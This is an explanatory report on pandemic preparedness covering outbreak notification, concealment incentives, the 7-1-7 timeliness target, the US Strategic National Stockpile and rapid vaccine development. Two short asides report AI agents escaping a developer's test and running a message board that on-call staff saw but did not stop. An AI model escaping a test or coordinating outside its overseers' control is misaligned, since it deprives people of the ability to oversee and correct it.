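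The Emergency Committee was divided over whether to declare an emergency when it met on 22 and 23 January, and the Director-General waited. He declared one a week later, when the virus had reached 18 countries outside China. Scientists did not need the declaration to start designing COVID-19 vaccines, which they did as soon as the virus's genome became public on 11 January. Many governments did little in February despite the declaration.

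The longest delay in both outbreaks came after WHO had the information. A stricter notification deadline would have saved at most a few days in either one. Better diagnosis in Guinea would have saved up to two months, and openness about person-to-person spread in Wuhan might have saved two or three weeks. An alarm level below full emergency could also have helped, because WHO could have warned everyone before deciding whether these were full emergencies.

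### Why governments hide outbreaks

A country that reports an outbreak may lose tourists, export orders and air links within days. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa identified the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and their government promptly announced it. Other countries banned flights from southern Africa almost immediately, although the variant was already spreading elsewhere.

In a simplified calculation, a government that reports an outbreak loses *T* in trade and travel. If it hides the outbreak, others may discover it anyway, with probability *q*, and the country then loses *T* plus *R* for the extra damage to its reputation. Whether or not the outbreak is discovered, hiding it also costs *E* for the additional illness while the country goes without outside help. Hiding therefore costs *q*(*T* + *R*) + *E* on average, and the government gains by reporting only if *T* is smaller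 than this. If *T* is 100 million dollars, *R* is 20 million and *E* is 10 million, the chance of discovery must exceed 75 per cent for the government to gain by reporting.

Governments do not make this calculation so coldly, and local officials may hide an outbreak from the national government for fear of losing their jobs. Still, the calculation shows how rules can encourage reporting by making discovery more likely, reducing the losses that follow a report, or increasing the help a country receives.

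The Regulations are strongest on discovering outbreaks. WHO can use unofficial reports, other countries must report cases that arrive from abroad, and a government must respond when WHO asks it to verify a report. If the government refuses WHO's offer to help assess the outbreak, WHO may share what it knows with other states when the danger justifies it. Laboratories, travellers and the internet have also made a large outbreak hard to hide for long, though a fast-spreading virus may spread widely if it is hidden for even a few weeks.

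The protection against trade and travel bans is much weaker. One aim of the Regulations is to avoid unnecessary interference with traffic and trade, but Article 43 lets states take additional health measures that can depart from WHO's recommendations. Negotiators discussed limits on this freedom before 2024, but agreed only that the Director-General could help the countries concerned talk to each other. No one can fine a state for imposing an unjustified ban or concealing an outbreak. A new committee on implementation, which the amendments required to hold its first meeting by September 2026, can advise and encourage states but cannot enforce the rules.

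There is also little money for countries that report. Developing countries asked for a new fund, but the amendments only created a mechanism to coordinate existing funding.

The United States uses a more direct remedy in poultry farming. If bird flu reaches a flock, the Department of Agriculture destroys the birds and pays the farmer for them. It pays nothing for birds that have already died of the infection, so a farmer who delays reporting loses money on each bird that dies in the meantime. Experts consulted by GAO considered this a good incentive to report early and suggested extending the payments to dairy farms, although cattle would cost far more. Compensating a country for lost tourism would be harder still, because people would struggle to agree on how much of the loss its report had caused.

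A frontier developer whose agents escape from a test faces a similar calculation, because disclosure may drive away customers or invite prosecution. In July, Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. Foreign laboratories can detect an outbreak when travellers carry it across a border, but outsiders have no comparable way to detect an AI incident that stays inside one company.

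### The 7-1-7 target

The 24-hour rule covers only the time between an official assessment and a notice to WHO. The 7-1-7 target covers more of the process. It was introduced in July 2021, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, a study of Liberia. Under the target, health workers should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence and notify the responsible public health authority within one day of detection. Responders should then complete seven early actions within another seven days.

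What a country can claim about its speed depends on how these terms are defined. Time is counted from the first patient's symptoms if the disease is new to the area, or from when cases rise above a preset level if it is always present. Detection is the date any source first records the event. The seven actions are to start an investigation, assess the risk, confirm the cause in a laboratory, treat patients and control infection in hospitals, begin countermeasures in the community, inform the public and set up coordination. By these definitions, Guinea took 29 days to detect Ebola and another eight weeks to confirm it in a laboratory.

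*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 public health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. Government officials reconstructed the dates from records, noted what had caused or prevented delays, and then checked the findings at a one-day workshop in each country.

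| Type of event | Events | Detected within 7 days | Notified within 1 day | Early response complete within 7 days | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral haemorrhagic fevers | 11 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vaccine-preventable diseases | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Respiratory diseases | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Diseases from food or water | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Diseases carried by insects and similar vectors | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
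| Other events | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 41 | 22 | 29 | 20 | 11 |

Only 27 per cent of the events met the whole target, although the median times were close to it, at six days for detection, under a day for notification and eight days for the response. The slowest detection took 157 days. Responses began within a day of notification in 80 per cent of cases, so the usual difficulty was completing the seven actions.

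Results were best for viral haemorrhagic fevers, which have received a lot of investment. This group includes Ebola, though the sample contained no Ebola outbreaks. Results were worst for measles and other vaccine-preventable diseases, which suggests that familiarity with a disease does not guarantee a fast response.

The causes of delay may be the study's most useful result. Health workers' failure to suspect the disease was the most common obstacle to detection, accounting for 12 of 41 recorded bottlenecks. OpenAI's on-call staff had a comparable problem in June, when they saw the agents' message board but did not treat it as a reason to stop the run. The most common problem with notification was that whoever found the outbreak failed to tell the right authority. The most common problem with the response was a lack of money and other resources at the start. After Nigeria set up a fund for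 early investigations, its median time to respond fell from six days to two, according to an earlier study that Bochner and colleagues cite.

These figures do not measure how well the five countries normally perform. Each country chose events that had usable records and represented the risks it faced, and officials judged their own work. If the date of one of the seven actions was missing, the researchers used the latest date they had, which could make a response look faster than it was. Three of the researchers had helped to propose the target in 2021. The researchers acknowledge that the sample's results cannot be generalised, and they had not yet tested whether meeting the target reduces illness or deaths.

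Larger studies avoid some of these problems. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covered all 1,435 events in Thailand that met the national criteria between January 2024 and June 2025. Half met the full target. Responders acted on time in 99 per cent of events involving dangerous communicable diseases, but detected only 71 per cent of them on time. None of the events in hotels met the target. Thailand's overall success rate was about twice that of the other five countries, but the results are not directly comparable because its study included every qualifying event and theirs included a small selection of serious ones.

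Three WHO officials, Mayigane, Vedrasco and Chungong (2023), welcomed the approach in *7-1-7* as a complement to the reviews that WHO already encourages during and after an emergency. The approach's main advantage over a checklist of laboratories and plans is that it uses evidence from real outbreaks. Bochner and colleagues found obstacles, such as conflict, poor mobile coverage and public distrust, that had no indicator in WHO's standard evaluation of national capacity.

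### Gaps in American surveillance

Rich countries also have trouble connecting their surveillance systems. GAO convened 18 experts in April and May 2025 and published their suggestions in July 2026. It did not test or endorse their views, so these are informed opinions about where the gaps lie rather than audit findings.

The experts complained mainly that nobody has the authority to direct surveillance across the federal agencies. The CDC monitors disease in humans, the Department of Agriculture in livestock, and the Department of the Interior in wildlife, yet an estimated 75 per cent of emerging infectious diseases can pass between animals and people. The experts wanted a leadership group covering all the agencies. The group would have power over budgets if it sat in the White House, but a department would better protect it from changes of administration.

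A joint unit for human, animal and environmental health has existed since 2024, but it has no such authority. It planned a working group on surveillance, then paused it because of other priorities, including the New World screwworm, a parasitic fly that was moving north through Mexico.

The data have gaps too. States do not have to send case reports to the CDC, local health departments struggle with demanding requests and old technology, and many systems cannot exchange information. The experts also noted that sewage testing is not always done where it would be most useful. Pets and wild animals that nobody hunts receive little attention. During recent outbreaks, some people became less willing to get tested or report an infection, and better software cannot supply the data lost as a result.

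Several of these problems are old. Congress required a nationwide network for near real-time health data, and in 2022 GAO recommended that the health department prioritize it. As of June 2026, the department had not carried out several of the related recommendations. American cuts to disease surveillance abroad may make matters worse. The experts feared that the United States would learn of new diseases only after they arrived.

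The federal government also seems to know too little about the state and local authorities it would rely on in an outbreak. Another 2026 GAO report recommended that the health department collect and analyse information on how well prepared those authorities are and what they lack, and the department agreed.

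## The US Strategic National Stockpile

The Strategic National Stockpile is the US government's reserve of drugs, vaccines, protective equipment and other medical supplies for emergencies that local stocks cannot cover. Congress created it in 1999, with $51 million, to prepare for biological and chemical attacks. Officials have since drawn on it after hurricanes and during outbreaks of influenza, Ebola, Zika, COVID-19 and mpox. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, has run it since 2018.

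### Who decides what it holds

The law sets few requirements for what the stockpile should contain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile* (2023), a briefing for Congress, the health secretary decides which threats to prepare for and how much to buy. The secretary takes advice from a committee of officials from the health, defence, intelligence, agriculture and other departments.

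GAO's *HHS Should Address Strategic National Stockpile Requirements and Inventory Risks* (2022), an audit for Congress, describes how the committee used to work. Each year, specialists ranked products by five weighted criteria:

- how critical the product would be in an emergency
- how many other threats it could counter
- how well it works
- how easily and cheaply the government could maintain it
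- how readily people could use it

The committee then recommended which types and quantities to buy about three years after each review. Its 2016 review, for example, started from the stock held in March 2016 and guided purchases for the 2019 fiscal year.

This process broke down shortly before COVID-19. ASPR considered the committee too slow and began reorganising it after 2017. It then skipped the three annual reviews that should have guided purchases for 2020 to 2022, because it had not made anyone responsible for completing them. Stockpile staff instead relied on the 2016 review and on instructions from the head of ASPR.

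ASPR wrote the next two reviews largely on its own. They did not meet most of the requirements Congress had added in 2019. Both assumed that manufacturers could supply any quantity the government wanted, even though manufacturers could not do so during the pandemic under way at the time.

### From the warehouse to the patient

A state, local, tribal or territorial government asks for supplies from the stockpile, and ASPR decides whether it can meet the request in full, in part or not at all. There is no fixed trigger for release, and nobody has to declare an emergency first. The secretary can also send supplies in advance to an event of national importance.

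How quickly supplies arrive depends on how the government stores them.

| Form of storage | Delivery time | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-packed containers, called push packages | Within 12 hours of the decision to send them | The whole package arrives, whether or not people need all of it |
| Stock that suppliers hold and rotate | 24 to 36 hours | Suppliers need enough other customers |
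| Local caches of nerve-agent antidotes | Already nearby | Each cache serves only its own area |

Push packages contain antibiotics, intravenous fluids, bandages and other supplies that are useful in many emergencies. As of 2008, they made up less than 5 per cent of the stockpile. Most of the rest is kept in federal warehouses at undisclosed locations, where staff can pick out the items a state requests. People exposed to nerve agents may need treatment within minutes, so the government has placed antidotes at more than 1,340 sites around the country.

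Under the supplier arrangement, a company keeps an agreed quantity ready for the government. It sells the older stock to ordinary customers and replaces it with new stock, so the government pays a fee but never has to replace expired goods. This works only for products with enough other buyers. The government wants such large quantities of some antibiotics that a supplier could not sell them all before they expired. The health department ended all these contracts in 2017, arguing that they cost too much or did not meet other goals, but began signing new ones during COVID-19. By June 2022, such contracts made up about a tenth of the stockpile's contracts.

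Testing can delay the replacement of other medicines. The Defense Department and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, set up a programme in 1986 to extend expiry dates this way. According to ASPR's *Inventory Overview*, stockpile staff send the FDA samples of a batch nearing its expiry date. If the medicine is still stable, the FDA usually adds 12 to 24 months to that date, and it may add more after further tests. The extension covers only that batch, and only if it is kept under the same conditions. Staff remove any batch that fails the tests.

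Stockpile staff stopped printing new expiry dates on the packages in 2012 because relabelling was expensive and they could not send out the stock while they were doing it. A hospital may therefore receive medicine that looks expired and have to rely on a letter or a website for the true date. As of September 2023, states could not use the testing programme for their own stockpiles, so they may have to discard medicine that a federal warehouse would keep.

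States and cities handle the last step. They must have plans to receive, store and distribute the supplies, and they pay the costs once they have received them. GAO's *HHS Should Address Strategic National Stockpile Coordination Challenges* (2024) found that during COVID-19 and mpox, local authorities did not always know how to request supplies or whom to ask, which led to delays. It also found that some tribes had trouble finding places to receive and store deliveries.

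States may soon have more to do. ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) says that state and local stockpiles should be the first source of products that anyone can buy, while the federal stockpile concentrates on specialised ones. Supplies kept nearby can reach patients sooner, but state stockpiles have no dedicated federal funding, so residents of states that choose not to pay for one may wait longer. The president's budget for 2027 would also abolish the Hospital Preparedness Program, whose grants states can use to practise receiving federal supplies.

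### When it pays to hold a supply

A product is worth storing when its expected benefit per year exceeds the yearly cost of keeping it. Suppose a hypothetical treatment costs $100 and keeps for five years, so replacing it costs an average of $20 a year. Storage adds $5 a year, for a total of $25. If having the treatment when someone needs it is worth $10,000, storing it is worthwhile when the yearly chance of needing it exceeds 25 ÷ 10,000, or 0.25 per cent, which is an average of one emergency every 400 years.

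More generally, let *c* be the price, *T* the number of years the product keeps, *s* the yearly cost of storage and *V* the value of having it when someone needs it. The break-even chance is (*c*/*T* + *s*)/*V*. Small changes in circumstances can change it a lot.

| Illustrative case | Yearly cost | Value if needed | Break-even yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment keeps for five years | $25 | $10,000 | 0.25% |
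| Treatment keeps for one year | $105 | $10,000 | 1.05% |
| Free testing extends its life to seven years | $19.29 | $10,000 | 0.19% |
| Supplier rotates it for a $10 yearly fee | $10 | $10,000 | 0.10% |
| Only half the doses reach patients in time | $25 | $5,000 | 0.50% |

Poor distribution therefore raises the break-even chance as much as doubling the yearly cost would. A health department may get more from the stockpile by improving its delivery plans than by persuading Congress to buy more medicine.

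The best choice also depends on whether planners know which disease to expect. Suppose the chance of a serious outbreak is 1 per cent a year, and any of ten equally likely diseases could cause it. A drug that works against only one of them then has a 0.1 per cent chance of being needed each year. Storing it costs $25 a year and brings an average benefit of $10. Storing a drug for each of the ten diseases would cost $250 a year and bring $100. A general treatment that helped against all ten, but was worth only $3,000 when needed, would cost $25 a year and bring $30. Only the general treatment is worth buying, even though it is much less effective than the right specific drug.

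The proportions in the example are fairly realistic. GAO found that from 2015 to 2021 the health department committed about $4.8 billion to products for the stockpile and $1.6 billion to storage, transport, staff and other costs. These figures exclude COVID-19 relief money. That is one dollar of running costs for every three dollars of products, compared with one for every four in the example.

The chance of an emergency is much harder to estimate. Nobody has a good way to calculate the yearly probability of a smallpox attack, for example. The value of a dose also varies, because the first thousand doses are more likely to be used than the last thousand. A vaccine can also protect people who never receive it by slowing the spread of disease. Stockpiling a product is less useful if factories could make it in time, as they might with vaccines developed after a threat appears. The same calculation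 applies to stockpiles of computing power, except that the equipment becomes outdated instead of expiring.

### The mask shortages

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, officials released masks and other protective equipment from the stockpile, which depleted its supply of N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out fine particles. According to the Congressional Research Service, the health department then repeatedly chose to buy other products instead of replacing the respirators. From 2015 to 2021, it committed about $6 million of the stockpile's ordinary funding to protective equipment, or 0.1 per cent of what it spent on products.

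This looks like a poor decision even without hindsight. Officials had needed protective equipment from the stockpile in 2009 and again for Ebola in 2014, and masks help against many respiratory diseases. The example's threshold does not apply directly to masks, which are much cheaper than the treatment and prevent less harm each. But after two such needs in six years, a third was clearly not a remote possibility.

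When COVID-19 reached the United States, the stockpile held enough smallpox vaccine for a nationwide campaign but far too few respirators, and demand for critical supplies quickly exceeded what it held. *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively* (HHS OIG, 2023), an audit by the health department's inspector general, recommended that ASPR consider two weaknesses when it chooses what to buy: dependence on foreign suppliers and just-in-time ordering, in which buyers keep little in reserve and expect frequent deliveries. Both save money in normal years but fail when every country wants the same goods at once.

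The Congressional Research Service judged that demand would probably have exceeded supply even if the masks had been replaced, because nobody had planned for the stockpile to support the whole country through a long emergency. ASPR still describes the stockpile as a "short-term, stopgap buffer". A full supply of masks would probably have helped most in the first weeks, while manufacturers were increasing production.

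In 2020 and 2021, the health department committed $6.1 billion of relief funds from Congress to supplies for the stockpile, mostly ventilators and protective equipment. This was more than all the ordinary funding it committed to products from 2015 to 2021. The department also added testing swabs and sedatives for patients on ventilators, neither of which the stockpile had held before.

### Budget and condition in 2026

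The stockpile received $980 million in the 2025 fiscal year and $1 billion in 2026, according to ASPR's *FY2026 Operating Plan* (2026). For 2027, ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) requests $938.2 million. The request is lower only because it moves staff salaries to another part of the budget.

The government estimates that the stockpile needs more than twice as much. In a five-year plan published in July, ASPR (2026) put the need at $2.05 billion in 2027, $2.12 billion in 2028 and $2.32 billion in 2029. The estimate comes from agencies that would receive the money, so Congress has some reason to discount it. *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, a report by the infectious disease news service CIDRAP, compares these amounts with $750 million "this year", but that was the president's request for 2026, and Congress provided more.

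The agencies will probably get less than they asked for. Prashant Yadav, a specialist in medical supply at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CIDRAP that the plan lacks a coherent programme of action. He argued that responsibility is spread over too many agencies for the government to set clear priorities.

ASPR reports that the stockpile meets or exceeds all its performance targets, with supplies that are fully safe and effective and inventory records that are almost perfectly accurate. These self-reported measures suggest that the stored medicines work, but do not show whether there are enough of them. In 2022, GAO found that the stockpile held most of the recommended types of product but often not the recommended quantities. Officials blamed the budget, and did not adequately explain the resulting risks in their reviews to Congress. The government treats some details of the types and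 quantities as sensitive, so outsiders cannot easily tell how far it has closed the gaps since.

### Preparing for the last threat

Critics say that governments fill stockpiles for the previous emergency, and spending on the US stockpile supports this criticism. Congress raised the stockpile's budget from $52 million in 2001 to $645 million in 2002, after the September 11 attacks and a series of anthrax letters. The health department bought ventilators and masks after COVID-19 arrived.

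When officials failed to replace the masks after 2009, they were still preparing mainly for a biological attack like the one in 2001. Nearly $3.5 billion of the $4.8 billion committed from 2015 to 2021 went to products against anthrax and smallpox.

Much of this spending went to maintaining existing stocks. One anthrax vaccine expires after four years and a smallpox pill after seven, so a large purchase commits the government to buying again. In December 2019 the health department expected to spend $1.04 billion on anthrax and smallpox in 2022. Congress gave the entire stockpile $845 million that year, although a separate fund, Project BioShield, also pays for some of the products. The fund was set up to buy products with no ordinary market, sometimes before FDA approval. By 2023 it had added 25 products to the stockpile, each bringing new storage and replacement costs.

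The other criticism is that the money goes to the best-organised suppliers. Four anthrax and smallpox products from a single manufacturer accounted for $1.7 billion, more than a third of the spending on products. The US government was the main customer for these products, and the 2016 review had recommended buying them to sustain production. Critics can reasonably call these purchases a subsidy for a company with no competitors. But if the company stopped production, the government might be unable to replace the stock at any price, and few rivals would enter a market with one large buyer.

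These figures show that the government depended on a supplier, but not that lobbying decided what it bought. The Alliance for Biosecurity, an advocacy group, asked for $1.588 billion for the stockpile in its *FY 2026 Appropriations Requests* (2025), compared with the $980 million that Congress had provided for 2025. The request matched the amount in the government's own multiyear plan, so it is weak evidence that lobbyists had pushed officials away from their own priorities. The rules for choosing products are a better reason for concern. A 2019 law requires ASPR to give products equal consideration whether or not the government paid to develop them. By 2022 ASPR had not documented how it would do this, although two-thirds of the spending since 2015 had gone to products developed with its support.

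Defenders of stockpiling reply that some goods are useful against many threats. Masks and intravenous fluids are examples, but even specialised products can have other uses. Some anthrax medicines also treat plague and tularaemia, another bacterial disease, and officials used smallpox vaccine against mpox in 2022. Anyone who considered only the chance of a smallpox attack would have thought the vaccine a waste of money.

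The government has also begun to store ingredients for common medicines. ASPR's *Strengthening America’s Pharmaceutical Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the first went into a separate reserve at the end of 2025. The reserve now includes ingredients for painkillers, antibiotics, hormones and drugs that open the airways. These ingredients could be useful in almost any emergency that interrupts imports, but turning them into finished medicines still takes time and working factories.

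In the July plan, technologies that work against several or unknown threats make up about 65 per cent of the total estimated need. That share covers four health agencies and includes much research, so it does not measure what is in the warehouses. The president's actual request for 2027 only partly reflects the plan's emphasis on these technologies. It includes $327 million for the budget line that supports the ingredient reserve, but cuts advanced research on new countermeasures by $290 million and provides nothing for a $10 million programme on "Disease X", health officials' name for a serious disease not yet identified.

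## Developing vaccines during an emergency

The alternative to a stockpile is the ability to develop and make a countermeasure quickly once a new disease appears. Patients then have to wait while scientists and manufacturers work.

COVID-19 vaccines show how short that wait can be. The virus's genome became public on 11 January 2020, and the FDA authorised the first vaccine for emergency use eleven months later. No earlier vaccine had reached American patients nearly as fast. Manufacturers had an easier task in the 2009 influenza pandemic, because they already made flu vaccines every year and could license the new one as a routine change of strain. Even so, according to *Developing Covid-19 vaccines at pandemic speed*, that vaccine was not available until after the pandemic had peaked in the Northern Hemisphere.

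### How developers saved time

Vaccine development usually goes one step at a time. Researchers choose a part of the virus to target, test a candidate in cells and animals, and then run human trials in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety, usually in fewer than 100 healthy volunteers. Phase 2 involves up to a few hundred people, and phase 3 can involve many thousands. Companies prefer this order partly because it lets them learn of a failure before paying for the last trials, which cost the most.

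Earlier research shortened the first steps. Scientists who had studied related coronaviruses already knew that the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter human cells, was a promising target. Developers also had vaccine platforms, production technologies they could adapt to a new virus by changing one component. An mRNA vaccine, for example, gives human cells the genetic instructions for making the spike protein, so its designers needed only the virus's genome and did not have to grow the virus. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that one company had more than ten earlier animal safety studies of its platform and saw no need for new ones. The first human trials were under way by the end of March 2020.

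Companies saved further time by running later steps in parallel. At least three of the six companies that GAO examined began human trials before finishing certain animal studies. All five that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before completing phase 1. One company spent three weeks reviewing its phase 2 data and preparing for phase 3, work that might normally have taken six months. Without that saving of about five months, a vaccine authorised in December would not have been authorised until May.

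Nobody can say exactly how much of the time saved came from companies working in parallel and how much came from earlier platform research. A government can pay companies to work in parallel after an emergency begins, but ten years of platform research has to happen beforehand.

The faster schedule had some drawbacks. One company did not look for the lowest effective dose, so it may have used more vaccine per person than necessary. The first two authorised vaccines were about 95 per cent effective in trials, but half the participants had been followed for less than about two months, whereas a full licence application typically includes at least six months of safety data. Trials on either schedule would have missed very rare side effects. Early reports after authorisation showed 11.1 severe allergic reactions per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine. At that rate, a trial that gave 20,000 people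 one dose each would have only 0.2 cases on average.

### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments, on 15 May 2020. It aimed to produce 300 million vaccine doses, with the first available by January 2021. Officials looked for vaccine candidates that had good early data, could enter phase 3 trials by November 2020, and could be manufactured at a scale of more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

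Operation Warp Speed chose vaccines that used different technologies, in case one proved unsafe, ineffective or hard to manufacture. It originally planned to support eight vaccines, two on each of four platforms, according to gutsandgrowth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*, a blog post that quotes an article by the programme's leaders. The government announced support for six, on three platforms.

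| Platform | How it works | Companies | Position in January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRNA | Tiny fat particles carry instructions for the spike protein into cells | Pfizer/BioNTech; Moderna | Both authorised |
| Viral vector | A virus that cannot reproduce carries the instructions | Janssen; AstraZeneca | Both in phase 3 |
| Protein | The injection contains the spike protein and an ingredient that strengthens the immune response | Novavax; Sanofi/GSK | Novavax in phase 3; Sanofi/GSK in earlier trials |

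Only the protein platform had already produced vaccines licensed in the United States. A more cautious programme might have backed only that platform, and would then have had no vaccine to distribute in December.

The government also paid to manufacture doses on a large scale before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a trial failed, the doses would be worthless, but if it succeeded, people could have them at once. Suppose the doses cost *M*, the vaccine succeeds with probability *p*, and having the doses earlier is worth *B*. The government would have bought a successful vaccine anyway, so early manufacture wastes money only when the vaccine fails. Early manufacture is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*M*. With *M* at $1 billion and *p* at 0.4, *B* must exceed $1.5 billion.

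Ending a pandemic a few months sooner is worth far more than that. By the end of 2020 the two departments had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines, while a single relief law passed in March 2020 provided over $2 trillion. The same gamble would be much harder to justify for a disease that affected a few hundred people.

The programme helped companies in different ways. Moncef Slaoui, its chief adviser, told BioCentury that Pfizer carried all the financial risk for its vaccine, and that the government mainly contributed a financial incentive to take that risk. The other five companies worked with the programme's staff every day. Pfizer's vaccine was the first to be authorised, so a promise to buy may be enough for a large company that can absorb the loss if its vaccine fails. Smaller developers would probably have needed money in advance.

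Production was slower than planned. By 31 January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March. Too few factories could fill and seal vials, and one manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that had previously been ready to ship within a week. Officials gave vaccine makers priority on 18 supply contracts, sped up visas for foreign engineers and lent 16 defence staff to check quality at two factories. These measures helped, but to avoid the shortage the government would have needed to train staff and expand factories before the pandemic.

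### The value of several candidates

Officials backed so many vaccines to raise the chance that at least one would succeed. Suppose six candidates each have a 40% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that all six fail is 0.6⁶, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%.

| Number of candidates | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
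| 2 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.98 |

Each additional vaccine candidate raises the chance of at least one success by less than the one before, but one success may not be enough, because a single company might not be able to supply a whole country. With six candidates, the chance that at least two succeed is about 0.77, which is a good reason to continue past the third or fourth.

The calculation overstates the chance of success if the candidates can fail for the same reason. All six vaccines targeted the spike protein. Suppose there was a 20 per cent chance that this was the wrong target and every candidate would fail. If it was the right target, suppose each would succeed independently with probability 0.5, so that each still has a 0.4 chance overall (0.8 × 0.5). The chance of at least one success is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.5⁶), or about 0.79. Adding more candidates with the same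 target could not raise it above 0.8, but adding one with a different target could.

Vaccines on the same platform also share risks. If both vaccines on each platform always succeeded or failed together, the programme would have had only three independent chances, and the result would be 0.78. All six companies needed some of the same scarce supplies, so a shortage could delay every vaccine at once. Before paying for another similar candidate, a planner should therefore ask what could make all of them fail.

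### The 100 Days Mission

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is a partnership of governments and philanthropies. Its 100 Days Mission is to develop a safe, effective and accessible vaccine against a virus with pandemic potential in as little as 100 days.

Descriptions of the 100 Days Mission differ on when the 100 days begin. Premium Times' *CEPI seeks $2.5bn to prevent future pandemic devastation* counts from the virus's identification, while the *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) counts from the declaration of an international emergency. That report is by the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), a temporary body that tracks progress towards the mission. For COVID-19, the 100 days would have ended on 20 April 2020 if counted from the genome's publication and on 9 May if counted from the declaration. The choice would have mattered far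 more for Ebola in 2014, when WHO declared an emergency 138 days after Guinea notified it of the outbreak.

The plan depends on doing as much work as possible before an outbreak. CEPI supports prototype vaccines for families of related viruses. Researchers develop a vaccine against one member of a family and learn which part of the virus to target and which vaccine platform to use. If a dangerous relative appears, they can reuse most of that work and change the genetic sequence. IPPS wants the designs and data kept in a shared library, but its partners have not yet agreed on who would run it and who would own the data. A prototype helps less against a virus from an unstudied family.

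Researchers can also plan trials in advance by writing a master protocol, a general plan that covers several possible vaccines. Regulators and ethics committees approve it before they know which virus they will face, so doctors can start enrolling volunteers soon after an outbreak begins. WHO, CEPI and networks of trial sites were testing such protocols in 2025.

CEPI seeks access to regional factories that could make one to two billion vaccine doses. An idle factory would be expensive, and it would be hard to keep skilled staff there, so most plans rely on surge capacity, meaning factories that make ordinary medicines between outbreaks and switch to vaccines in an emergency. Japan expects to have such factories by 2028.

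Supporters of the mission argue that the benefit could be enormous. allAfrica's *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future* cites models suggesting that vaccines could have saved more than eight million additional lives if they had been available 100 days after scientists identified COVID-19. It also estimates that future pandemics will cause average losses of more than $700 billion a year. CEPI's plan for 2027 to 2031 costs $3.6 billion, or $720 million a year, so it would pay for itself if it reduced those losses by about 0.1 per cent. Both estimates are uncertain, and CEPI published them in an appeal for money, but the benefit could be much smaller and still exceed the cost.

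### Progress and cuts by 2026

IPPS concluded in January 2026 that the 100-day target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Vaccines were further along than tests or treatments. In 2025, vaccines against MERS and Lassa fever entered phase 2 trials, and the first phase 2 trial of a Nipah vaccine began. CEPI's projects covered 13 virus families. But few funders pay for late-stage trials of vaccines against diseases that are not spreading, and nobody has properly tested whether the separate parts of the system would start quickly together.

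The system also depends heavily on the United States, which accounts for 72 per cent of mRNA products in clinical development. On 5 August 2025, the US health department announced it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million and would start no new ones. It let some contracts in their final stages finish and did not cut other uses of mRNA. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., claimed that mRNA vaccines fail to protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and said the money would go to vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate.

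Protection that fades after some months can still save many lives at the start of a pandemic, although vaccines that kept working against new variants would be valuable. The claim that mRNA vaccines do not work is hard to reconcile with their 2020 trial results. Whole-virus vaccines, one of the department's preferred alternatives, also require manufacturers to grow the virus, a slow step that all the Warp Speed vaccines avoided. The decision therefore weakened the part of the system best suited to a fast response.

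The government separately cancelled more than $700 million in funding for Moderna's mRNA vaccine against bird flu. CEPI provided $54.3 million for late-stage development in December 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anti-vaccine sentiment threatens pandemic preparedness* (2026). That kept the project going but replaced less than a tenth of the cancelled funding. CEPI also had to raise $2.5 billion for its own plan. In September 2026, Ethiopia, Norway and the United Kingdom pledged $240 million (CEPI, 2026).

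### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

An outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, declared in May 2026, soon showed that the mission was still far from its goal. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the virus behind most Ebola outbreaks, and there was no approved vaccine against it. By 30 November there had been over 12,100 confirmed cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

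That day, more than 180 days after the outbreak was declared, researchers gave volunteers the first doses in a trial to find out whether a vaccine made for this virus prevents the disease. Developers could draw on earlier work. The University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India built the vaccine on ChAdOx1, the platform behind AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, and scientists already had a licensed vaccine against the related virus. Violence in the region, including attacks on health workers, has made the outbreak hard to control and has probably made trials harder to organise.

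Some preparation did help. The trial, called Tumaini, can test several vaccines under one plan, so the Oxford vaccine was added to a study that had begun in October with Ervebo, the existing Ebola vaccine. CEPI also backed several vaccines at once, as Warp Speed had. By August it was supporting five made for Bundibugyo virus, chosen to use different technologies and so improve the odds of success, according to CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026).

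### The limits of speed

More money cannot make people's immune systems respond faster. Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine required two doses 21 days apart, and the trial then followed participants for a median of about two months. Together, these periods took roughly 80 days, which would leave fewer than three weeks of a 100-day schedule to design the vaccine, make the first doses and enroll volunteers.

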